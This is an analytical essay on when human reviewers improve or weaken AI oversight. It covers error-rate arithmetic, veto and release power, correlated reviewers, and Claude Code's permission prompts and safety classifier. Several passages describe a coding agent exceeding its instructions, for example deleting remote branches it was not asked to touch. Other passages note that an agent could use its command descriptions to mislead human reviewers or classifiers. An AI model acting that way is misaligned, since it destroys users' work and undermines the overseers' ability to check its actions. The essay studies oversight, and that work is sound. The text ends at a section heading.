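# When adding human reviewers weakens AI oversight

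## What is a human reviewer supposed to add?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene to reduce its risks. It considers oversight effective if harm becomes less likely and less severe. In the most familiar form, a person checks individual decisions, as when a radiologist signs off a machine's reading of a scan or a moderator reviews a post that software has removed. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but adding a person can make decisions worse.

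One example of a human reviewer is a programmer who approves or rejects commands from a coding agent, an AI model that writes software by issuing commands on the programmer's computer. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode that stops before most commands and displays a prompt. An example in Anthropic's documentation shows the description "Run the test suite", the command itself, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The programmer can answer yes, yes and don't ask again, yes and switch to automatic checking, or no. Yes is usually the right answer, but not always. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on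 their own machine.

The programmer who answers the prompt is a human reviewer, meaning a person who checks an AI system's output or proposed action and can change what happens to it. The programmer is also a human in the loop, because nothing runs until they answer. Two rates measure how well a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects or stops. The false override rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns, for instance by refusing a harmless command. Both are needed because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but also blocks every correct output.

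Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an attempt to measure the catch rate. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier, a second AI model that checks commands automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Careful engineers may well do better on their own systems, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is expected, but it is also consistent with alert fatigue, in which people respond appropriately less often as they receive more requests,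 and with rubber-stamping, in which they approve cases without examining them and their approval carries no information.

### The positions a reviewer can hold

Approving each command is only one of the jobs that go by the name of human review.

| Position | What the reviewer can do | What happens if the reviewer stops paying attention |
|---|---|---|
| Approving before an action | Nothing happens until the person agrees | Work stalls, or every error passes with a signature |
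| Vetoing | The action goes ahead unless the person halts it | Errors pass as they would have without a reviewer |
| Releasing a blocked case | The person may let through what the machine has stopped | Correct blocks come undone |
| Hearing an appeal | The person decides again after someone complains | The first decision stands |
| Monitoring afterwards | The person reads logs, changes or trends and orders corrections | The damage stays and may repeat |
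| Rating outputs for training | Developers use the person's scores to train a model | The mistake can spread to later cases |

Claude Code alone offers several of these. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a mode in which the programmer approves each action, another in which the agent edits files freely and the programmer reads the changes afterwards, and a third in which the programmer approves a written plan before any editing starts. In auto mode, now the default, the classifier decides, but the programmer can look up blocked actions and approve them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the program goes back to asking for approval. This is a simple form of selective escalation, in which a rule determines which cases go to a person. The reviewer's position seems to affect how people behave. Users reject 39% of plans, against 3% of individual permission requests, though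 a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Experienced users move from approving each step towards monitoring, and interrupt more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

Appeals are common in content moderation. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, cites Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, under which an algorithm may remove a post but "appropriately qualified staff" become involved afterwards. People can also monitor a system without reviewing individual cases. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a designer who watches a model's performance drift over many tasks and eventually retrains it.

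*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the person prevents harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises an action, and in machine learning the person supplies feedback for training. The user of an AI agent may now have all three roles, perhaps without noticing, while also trying to do their own work.

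The distinction with the largest practical effect is between veto power and release power. A reviewer with veto power can only stop what the machine would have allowed, while a reviewer with release power can let through what the machine has blocked. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate of the effect of each. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and let 116 through. The testers refused 6 of those 116, so adding their veto would have raised the number stopped to 943. They approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, so if they had held release power and made the same decisions, only 137 would have been stopped. People would presumably look harder at a command that a machine had just blocked, but the experiment did not test this.

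### Why a second look seems safe

The usual case for human review is that a person will catch some of the machine's errors, and that little is lost except time if they find none. This would be true if reviewers could change only incorrect decisions. But they can also change correct ones, so whether the total number of errors rises or falls depends partly on how many the machine was making to begin with. The expectation that reviewers will catch errors also rests on assumptions that may be false.

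The reviewer has to be able to see the error, which Gaube and colleagues divide into having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. A programmer who sees a deletion command may have no idea what else depends on the files, but does know what they meant by their request, which the classifier has to infer. Anthropic's engineers examined the dangerous actions that their classifier had let through and found that in most cases it had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed change to the code, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. The programmer's knowledge of what they meant is probably the best argument for asking them at all. The experiment with planted commands could hardly test this argument, since the testers had no projects of their own to protect.

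The reviewer must also try to do the job well. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, draws on work by Sterz and colleagues that lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Its example of failed intentions is Robodebt, a system that Australia used from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, and they had the authority and understanding to stop one. But management set targets that favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees sent them on without a proper review.

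Independence is harder to observe. Two checkers have correlated errors if they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, and the second then adds less than its accuracy suggests. In Anthropic's study, the classifier missed 116 commands. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of those commands, or about 16, but they caught only 6. These testers never saw the classifier's verdict, whereas a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it.

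Finally, the argument assumes that adding a reviewer doesn't change how everyone else works. Security planners have faced the same problem with guards. Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warned that posting more security forces at nuclear sites could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, drew the general lesson that guards, unlike spare parts in a machine, affect each other's performance, and thought this applied to almost any safety-critical job. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three mechanisms: common-mode error, in which one failure defeats several protections together; social shirking, in which each guard leaves the work to the others; and overcompensation, in which an organisation feels protected and takes more risks.

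### Four ways in which oversight can get worse

The most obvious way human reviewers can weaken oversight is by increasing the number of errors in the final decisions. This happens when they overturn more correct outputs than wrong ones, or release cases that the machine had rightly stopped. Simply counting errors can be misleading if some do far more harm than others. A hospital, for example, may accept several false alarms to avoid one missed tumour.

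Adding a reviewer can also give attackers a new target. Anyone with the authority to approve or release can fall victim to social engineering, in which attackers bypass a safeguard by deceiving or pressuring the people who operate it. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and its descriptions of commands from what the classifier reads, because the agent might otherwise argue persuasively that a dangerous step is fine. The prompt shown to human reviewers in the documentation includes such a description above the command. A person needs some explanation to understand what is on the screen, but the agent could use that explanation to mislead them.

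EDPS warns that organisations may also put less effort into testing if they expect human reviewers to catch whatever goes wrong. It cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. The providers had assumed that oncologists would catch such errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

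Lastly, a human check may create unjustified assurance or attract unjustified blame. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that there was an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of danger an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. Such a check can do damage without changing any decisions, because outsiders believe that someone is in charge, and the person who signed is the easiest to blame when something goes wrong.

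### Compared with what?

Anthropic's engineers tested their classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. They wrote that whether this is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". The classifier is a large improvement for a programmer who has switched off all the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for one who reads every command carefully. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

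Whether human review adds anything depends on whether the human-AI pair is compared with the person alone or with the AI alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites a study of lung cancer on CT scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI system about 80%. If the radiologists reached 70% with the system's help, a hospital that has only radiologists would do well to buy it, but a hospital that already runs the system should question whether its radiologists ought to overrule it. According to In-Mind, such in-between results are common where the AI is more accurate than the person. Human-AI synergy, in which the pair does better than either alone, is a much harder standard to meet.

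A third baseline is the AI with a different safeguard. Testers who stop 13.6% of dangerous commands are better than no check but much worse than a classifier that stops 89%. If the classifier is already in place, adding human reviewers makes sense only if catching the six additional dangerous commands justifies having people answer all the harmless prompts.

The other kinds of weakening need their own comparisons. To find out whether a reviewer has opened a way in for attackers, evaluators have to attack the system with and without that reviewer. To detect neglected testing, they have to compare the organisation's safety work before and after review began, because a sample of reviewed cases would not reveal it. To detect unjustified assurance, they have to compare what people believe the check does with what it measurably does.

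### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry that automation makes people worse at backing it up goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process plants. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. They leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. The main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

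Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of watching an automatic plant, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Yet operators are likely to take over when something has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in an emergency. Bainbridge also saw a problem with the next generation of operators, who would lack the training on manual systems that the current ones had.

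Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's more serious objection is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the computer is there to make better decisions than the operator, faster and with more information. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and human judgement that was not good enough to make them is a doubtful standard for accepting them. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible, and cited a 1980 experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because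 they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, saying that people who hand over more of the work lose the skills and awareness they need to oversee it. The parallel is imperfect, because a programmer at a permission prompt can usually take a minute to think and knows what the task was for, so the check is not impossible in Bainbridge's sense. The loss of practice carries over more directly, since a programmer who has stopped writing the code will find it harder to tell what a command would do to it. Bainbridge expected the problem to grow as the machines improved. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene,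 may require the greatest investment in operator training.

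## When does one reviewer raise the error rate?

Suppose a machine decides whether a payment is fraudulent, and a reviewer can either let its answer stand or reverse it. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one makes it right and reversing a right one makes it wrong. The result then depends on three numbers: the machine's error rate e, the reviewer's catch rate c and the reviewer's false override rate w. The reviewer misses a share 1 − c of the machine's errors, which leaves e(1 − c). By reversing correct answers, the reviewer also creates new errors at a rate of (1 − e)w. Together these give

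final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Without the reviewer, the error rate would be e. The reviewer removes ec and adds (1 − e)w, so review lowers the error rate only if ec is larger than (1 − e)w, which is the same as

c/w > (1 − e)/e

The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to reverse a wrong answer than a right one. The right side is the number of right answers the machine gives for every wrong one. A more accurate machine therefore needs a reviewer who is better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

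Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors (c = 0.5) and wrongly reverses 2% of its correct answers (w = 0.02), so that c/w is 25. If the machine is wrong in 10% of 10,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 500 of its 1,000 errors and spoils 180 of its 9,000 correct answers, which leaves 680 errors, or 6.8%. If the machine is wrong in only 1% of cases, the same reviewer corrects 50 errors and spoils 198 correct answers, and the error rate rises from 1% to about 2.5%. The reviewer raises the error rate whenever the machine's own error rate is below w/(c + w), here about 3.8%.

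| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected per 10,000 cases | Correct answers spoiled | Final error rate | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 160 | 11.6% | 86% |
| 10% | 500 | 180 | 6.8% | 74% |
| 3.8% | 192 | 192 | 3.8% | 50% |
| 1% | 50 | 198 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 200 | 2.0% | 2% |

The final error rate in this example cannot fall below 2%, however accurate the machine becomes, because the reviewer still spoils 2% of the correct answers. If the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches half of the errors must spoil fewer than one in 2,000 correct answers to lower the error rate. The calculation assumes that c and w stay the same as errors become rarer. If people catch a smaller share of rare errors, the reviewer does worse than the table suggests.

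An organisation usually can't measure the catch rate directly, since it doesn't know about the errors everyone missed. But review lowers the error rate exactly when more than half of the overrides are right, and the organisation can check that by re-examining a sample.

The formula also covers a reviewer who ignores the machine and decides every case afresh. If this person is right with probability h whether or not the machine is, then c equals h, w equals 1 − h, and the final error rate is 1 − h. The person has replaced the machine, which reduces errors only if the person is more accurate. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still help, but only by intervening selectively. Someone who is right 80% of the time would double the errors of a machine that is right 90% of the time by deciding every case. If they intervened only when they were sure, and corrected 30% of the machine's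 errors while spoiling 1% of its correct answers, the error rate would fall from 10% to 7.9%.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Counting all errors equally makes some sensible checks look counterproductive. In the Claude Code experiment, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Users in ordinary work turn down about 3% of permission requests. Surely not all of those refusals are mistakes, but if they were, and the testers wrongly refused harmless commands at the same rate, c/w would be about 4.5. The permission prompts would then reduce errors only if more than 18% of commands were dangerous. But wrongly approving a deletion may destroy days of work, whereas wrongly refusing a harmless command may waste only a few seconds.

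Let a missed error cost k times as much as a wrongful override. Review then lowers the total cost if

c/w > (1 − e)/(ke)

At a machine error rate of 1%, the reviewer with a 50% catch rate and a 2% false override rate more than doubles the number of errors. But if a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful override, the same reviewer almost halves the total harm. Counting a wrongful override as 1 unit of harm, the average harm per case without review is 1% of 100, or 1 unit. With review it is 0.52 units, of which 0.5 comes from missed errors and 0.02 from wrongful overrides. This reviewer reduces total harm if a missed error is more than about four times as harmful as a wrongful override. If the machine erred only once in 10,000 cases, a missed error would have to be about 400 times as harmful.

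The condition also has to account for the reviewer's time. If the time spent on each review is worth t units, the condition becomes kec > (1 − e)w + t. In the example the reviewer saves 0.48 units per case, so the time spent on each review has to be worth less than about half a wrongful override. Asking a programmer to approve a command probably meets that condition when the command is dangerous enough, but paying a specialist to re-examine every routine scan might not.

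*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of experiments on people working with AI, makes a similar point about radiology and bail decisions: even if an AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, it may be right to keep people involved if they reduce the number of rare but very harmful errors. This argument depends on the catch rate for those errors. A reviewer who corrects many trivial mistakes but misses the very harmful ones could have a respectable c and still prevent little harm.

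A cost ratio of 100 also assumes that the reviewer's own mistakes are the less harmful kind. Whether they are depends on the direction in which the reviewer is allowed to change the decision. The assumption is plausible for a radiologist who orders another test after a machine has found nothing, because a needless test does much less harm than a missed tumour. It is false for a radiologist who dismisses the machine's correct alarm, because that mistake is a missed tumour.

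### Veto power and release power

A reviewer with veto power sees only the requests that a screening machine has passed. If the machine passes a share m of attacks and the reviewer stops a share v of those, then a share m(1 − v) gets through. When the machine passes 1% of attacks, a reviewer who stops half of those it passes lowers the figure to 0.5%, and a reviewer who stops none leaves it at 1%. Veto power therefore cannot increase wrongful approvals, however careless the reviewer is, but it can increase wrongful refusals.

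This guarantee holds only while the machine's standard stays fixed. An organisation that trusts its reviewers may loosen that standard, perhaps to annoy fewer customers. If the machine then passes 3% of attacks and the reviewers stop half of those, 1.5% get through, which is more than the original machine let through without a reviewer. Sagan warned of this overcompensation in the case of nuclear guards.

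Release power has no such guarantee. If staff release a share r of the attacks that the machine has blocked, the share that gets through is m + (1 − m)r. With m at 1% and r at 10%, this is 10.9%, almost eleven times the machine's share alone. Even a seemingly low release rate has a large effect because the machine blocks 99 attacks for each one it misses. Giving staff veto power as well helps little. If they also stopped half of the attacks that the machine had passed, 10.4% would still get through. Even then, they could release no more than about one blocked attack in 200 to match the machine's 1% error rate.

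Organisations let staff release blocked requests because machines also block legitimate ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are attacks, and the machine blocks 99 of them along with 2% of the 9,900 genuine requests, or 198. Staff then release 90% of the blocked genuine requests and 10% of the blocked attacks. They let in about 178 genuine customers and about 10 attackers, so roughly 95% of their releases are right. If all errors count equally, the staff do excellent work. But if a successful attack does more than 18 times as much harm to the organisation as turning away a customer, it would be better off not letting staff release requests. Social engineering could also raise r above what ordinary cases suggest.

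### What the experiments found

All of this is arithmetic, and real reviewers might be discerning enough to pass the test easily. The best evidence comes from experiments that measure people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and found 74 that reported all three, with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons among them. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most participants could overturn the AI in either direction.

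The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted the results to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. It includes a correction because small samples tend to exaggerate the difference. If accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean a loss of 2.3 points. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small and one of about 0.5 is medium.

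On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So in the typical experiment, giving the whole task to the better of the two would have produced a better score.

When people were better alone, the human-AI combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). The break-even formula would lead one to expect this pattern, since a reviewer needs a higher c/w to improve on a stronger machine. The formula does not require it, because a weak reviewer who intervened only on the right cases could still help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust themselves.

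One experiment illustrates this with several tasks that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These figures put limits on c/w, if c counts only the errors that people replaced with the right answer. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, c/w has to exceed 2.7 for people to improve accuracy. For the hotel reviews, the fall from 73% to 69% means c/w was at most about 2.4, whatever the catch rate. For the birds, the rise to 90% is possible only if people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors and c/w was at least about 7.3. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference came from how well people could tell its right answers from its wrong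 ones.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose among a fixed set of options, as most reviewers do, g was −0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, g was 0.19, although with only 34 comparisons this could have been chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference to synergy, so a better display may not help a weak reviewer.

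The averages are a poor guide to any one system. Sampling error did not account for 97.7% of the variation between results (the heterogeneity statistic I²), and the researchers could explain only part of that variation. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or online workers with little reason to care about the outcome. The comparison also slightly understates how well the combination does relative to the baseline, because the baseline is the better of two measured scores, and when two scores are close, the higher one has probably benefited from luck. Above all, the studies ended in mid-2023 and mostly concerned older kinds of AI.

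### The same test with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. This time, AI agents did most of the work. They screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers, and they will repeat the process as new studies appear. By 26 October 2026, they had included 420 papers with 1,955 comparisons, almost none of them from the earlier set.

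People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). This shortfall persists with newer models, though it does not seem to have grown since the earlier review. The confidence interval for the shortfall, −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps with the older one, and leaving out eight unusual experiments changes the estimate to −0.20.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. An employer could use the other 91% to decide whether to give staff an AI, but not whether to put staff in charge of one. The 171 come from just 54 experiments, which may not be typical, and heterogeneity was high (I² = 93.8%).

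In the newer experiments, people gained a great deal from working with an AI when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was stronger. When the person is stronger, doing better than the person alone is synergy, so these results offer little support for the gain of 0.46 that the 2024 review found. The loss when a weaker person overrules a stronger machine follows fairly directly from the arithmetic, while the gain when a stronger person reviews a weaker machine may depend more on the task and on how the two work together.

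Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone (p = 0.005) or with the better of the two (p = 0.031). This would make sense, because someone doing a separate part has fewer chances to spoil the machine's correct answers. However, Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis. They tested many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. As of 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and their combined effect (g = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance.

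Using a model to select papers and extract their data adds a further source of error. In an audit of 30 papers at each stage, a model from another company agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and found no mistakes in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Two models may make the same mistakes, however, so their agreement may overstate the accuracy. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, but describe this as a sanity check.

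### How much a second judgement can add

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can raise the error rate by overruling it when it is right. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a person working alone is wrong in 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 2% of cases, only the AI is wrong in 8%, and only the person is wrong in 18%. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right about 69% of the time. If the person always insisted on their own answer, the error rate would rise to 20%, and if they always deferred to the AI, it would stay at 10%. To lower it, the person has to overrule the AI mainly in the 8% of cases where only the AI is wrong, but they often have little to go on except their own confidence and the AI's.

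Correlated errors leave even less to gain. If the person's error rate is h′ and the correlation between the two sets of errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

eh′ + ρ√(e(1 − e)h′(1 − h′))

If the AI's errors and the person's have a correlation of 0.4, the share of cases in which both are wrong rises from 2% to 6.8%. The AI is wrong and the person right in only 3.2% of cases instead of 8%, so even a person with perfect judgement about when to insist would catch 32% of the AI's errors rather than 80%. The person could still spoil a correct answer in 13.2% of cases.

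In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a threshold for how strongly errors can be correlated before no rule for combining the two parties' answers and confidence levels can beat the better party. Their model comes from signal detection theory. Each party receives a noisy signal and is more confident when the signal is clearer. Above the threshold, the remaining disagreements are mostly cases in which both parties are close to guessing, and no method of weighing their confidence can recover information that neither has.

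For two equally accurate parties who do little better than chance, the correlation threshold is about 0.5. The threshold is much less useful for accurate parties because the formula is exact only near chance. Yet Guo and colleagues illustrate it with radiologists who are right 75% of the time and pairs who are right 80% of the time. Entering 80% into the full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, which is meaningless because a correlation cannot exceed 1. A hospital should not use the threshold to decide whether its reviewers are independent enough.

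The general tendency has better support. In data from people and AI models labelling the same images, pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over their better member. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The gain was also larger (5.8 points versus 2.1) in pairs whose members differed most in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. These results come from mathematical rules that combine recorded answers, whereas a human reviewer has to weigh the answers mentally, usually without knowing how reliable their own confidence is.

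The theory also leaves out conversations in which a person and an AI reach an answer that neither had at the start. It suggests that a weaker reviewer is most likely to be useful when that person has information the machine lacks, such as what a programmer meant by a request.

### When the machine is usually better

In the 2026 analysis, AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decision tasks, but the two were much closer on creative ones. Medical diagnosis is one example. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates a simulated panel of medical experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system decides what to ask the patient, which tests to order and how to revise its hypotheses as results come in. Most medical AI instead receives all the information at once.

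*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes the test. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations, in which a doctor or an AI asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it.

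MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. The system also outscored physicians on a set of more typical emergency cases, 80% to 47%.

If a physician diagnosed the difficult cases alone and then replaced the machine's diagnoses with their own, the error rate would rise from 17% to 64%. In the emergency cases, it would rise from 20% to 53%. To improve on the machine in the difficult cases, a physician would have to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to change a right one to a wrong one. This is harder than in a yes-or-no decision, because a physician who notices that a diagnosis is wrong still has to find the right one.

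A physician may still be able to improve on the accuracy of a machine that is wrong in one of every six difficult cases. At that error rate, a physician who corrected 30% of the machine's errors would raise overall accuracy as long as they spoiled fewer than 6% of its correct diagnoses. The physicians in the study worked individually, and specialist teams might do better. The simulation also didn't measure treatment or patients' health, and a physician who suspects an error can order another test before settling on a diagnosis.

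Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. The comparison could show whether MAI-DxO or the physicians are more accurate with real patients, but it could not measure c or w, because the physicians will have no machine diagnosis to overrule.

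## Is a second reviewer better than one?

A second reviewer gives an organisation another chance to catch what the first one missed. Suppose either of two people can stop a harmful case, and each misses a share m of such cases. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a share m². Two people who each miss 30% would then let through only 9%. But reviewers with similar training who look at the same screen tend to miss the same cases. If r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

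m² + r·m(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 30% of cases (m) and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, both miss the same case 19.5% of the time. The second reviewer still helps, but the pair misses more than twice the 9% expected if their misses were independent.

Two reviewers can do worse than one if each puts in less effort because the other is there. Correlation between their misses can't cause this alone, because a case gets through only if both miss it. If a reviewer working alone misses a fraction m of cases, two independent reviewers let more through than one would once each misses more than √m. For someone who misses 30% alone, that threshold is about 55%, so effort would have to fall a great deal. A smaller drop is enough when the reviewers' misses are correlated.

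| Correlation between misses | Share both miss if each still misses 30% | Individual miss rate above which two do worse than one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 36% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

### Who has to agree

Two reviewers who can each overturn a decision also make more wrongful overrides. The reviewer in the single-reviewer calculation corrects half of the machine's errors and spoils 2% of its correct answers. Two such reviewers, working independently, would correct 75% of the errors and spoil almost 4% of the correct answers. If both had to agree to an override, they would correct only 25% of the errors but spoil 0.04% of the correct answers.

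| Machine's error rate | One reviewer | Either of two can override | Both must agree to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% |

If all errors are equally serious, letting either person override the machine reduces harm with the weaker machine and increases it with the stronger one. Of the three arrangements, only requiring both people to agree improves on the machine that errs in 1% of cases. This advantage depends heavily on the two people deciding independently. If their decisions had a correlation of 0.5, both when the machine is wrong and when it is right, the final error rate would be 1.6% instead of 0.8%, and the organisation would have fewer errors using the machine alone.

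The choice matters even more when reviewers can release cases the machine has blocked. If the machine passes 1% of attacks and one employee would release 10% of those it blocks, 10.9% get through. If either of two employees can release a case, the share rises to 19.8%, because an attacker has two people to try. If both have to agree, it falls to 2%, or to about 6.4% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same story fools them both. Bunn points out that people who handle nuclear weapons routinely work under such a two-person rule, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

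### Sagan's guards

Scott Sagan's argument about nuclear security guards, quoted at length in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, concerns how adding a person changes these numbers. Sagan uses jet engines to explain common-mode error. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. He assumes for his example that 40% of engine failures are of this kind. Boeing made a similar calculation for its 777 and concluded that two engines would be safer than three or more.

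A common-mode error is a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Among guards, it can be an insider who helps the attackers, and every new recruit might be one. People who review an AI system face a milder version when they all read the same misleading description. Adding reviewers doesn't fix this, and if each reviewer can release cases, it also creates more positions that an insider could hold.

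Guards can also shirk because, unlike spare engines, they know about each other. In Sagan's illustration, for which Bunn gives the numbers, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn then assumes instead that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. If one effective guard is enough, the two versions give the following results.

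| Guards | Sagan's version | Bunn's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

In both versions a second guard helps. The effect of adding more depends on an assumption for which Bunn found no public data. Bunn also suggests that guards might be more effective in larger groups, since a few who expect to be outgunned may run away. A reviewer may likewise find it easier to object when a colleague agrees.

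Sagan's main example of overcompensation is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the two rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. Managers who had wanted to postpone the launch changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold had affected both. Others dispute Sagan's reading and blame pressure to launch, or a culture in which NASA had gradually come to treat warning signs as normal.

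If operators loosened an AI system's approval threshold when they added the first reviewer, adding a second may not make up for it. Suppose the system's wrongful approvals rise from 1% to 5% and the first reviewer catches half of them, so 2.5% get through. A second, fully independent reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce this only to 1.25%. The organisation would be paying two people and still letting through more wrongful approvals than the stricter system did alone.

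When Ghaffarzadegan simulated the three mechanisms, only common-mode error was enough by itself to reduce security as guards were added. Shirking wasted guards and made the damage from common-mode error worse. Overcompensation left the system with little margin, so infiltration could later make it fail. The finding about shirking follows largely from how the model represents it. Guards never fall below 55% of their normal effectiveness, so doubling their number still makes the force at least 10% stronger.

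### Two nurses, one dose

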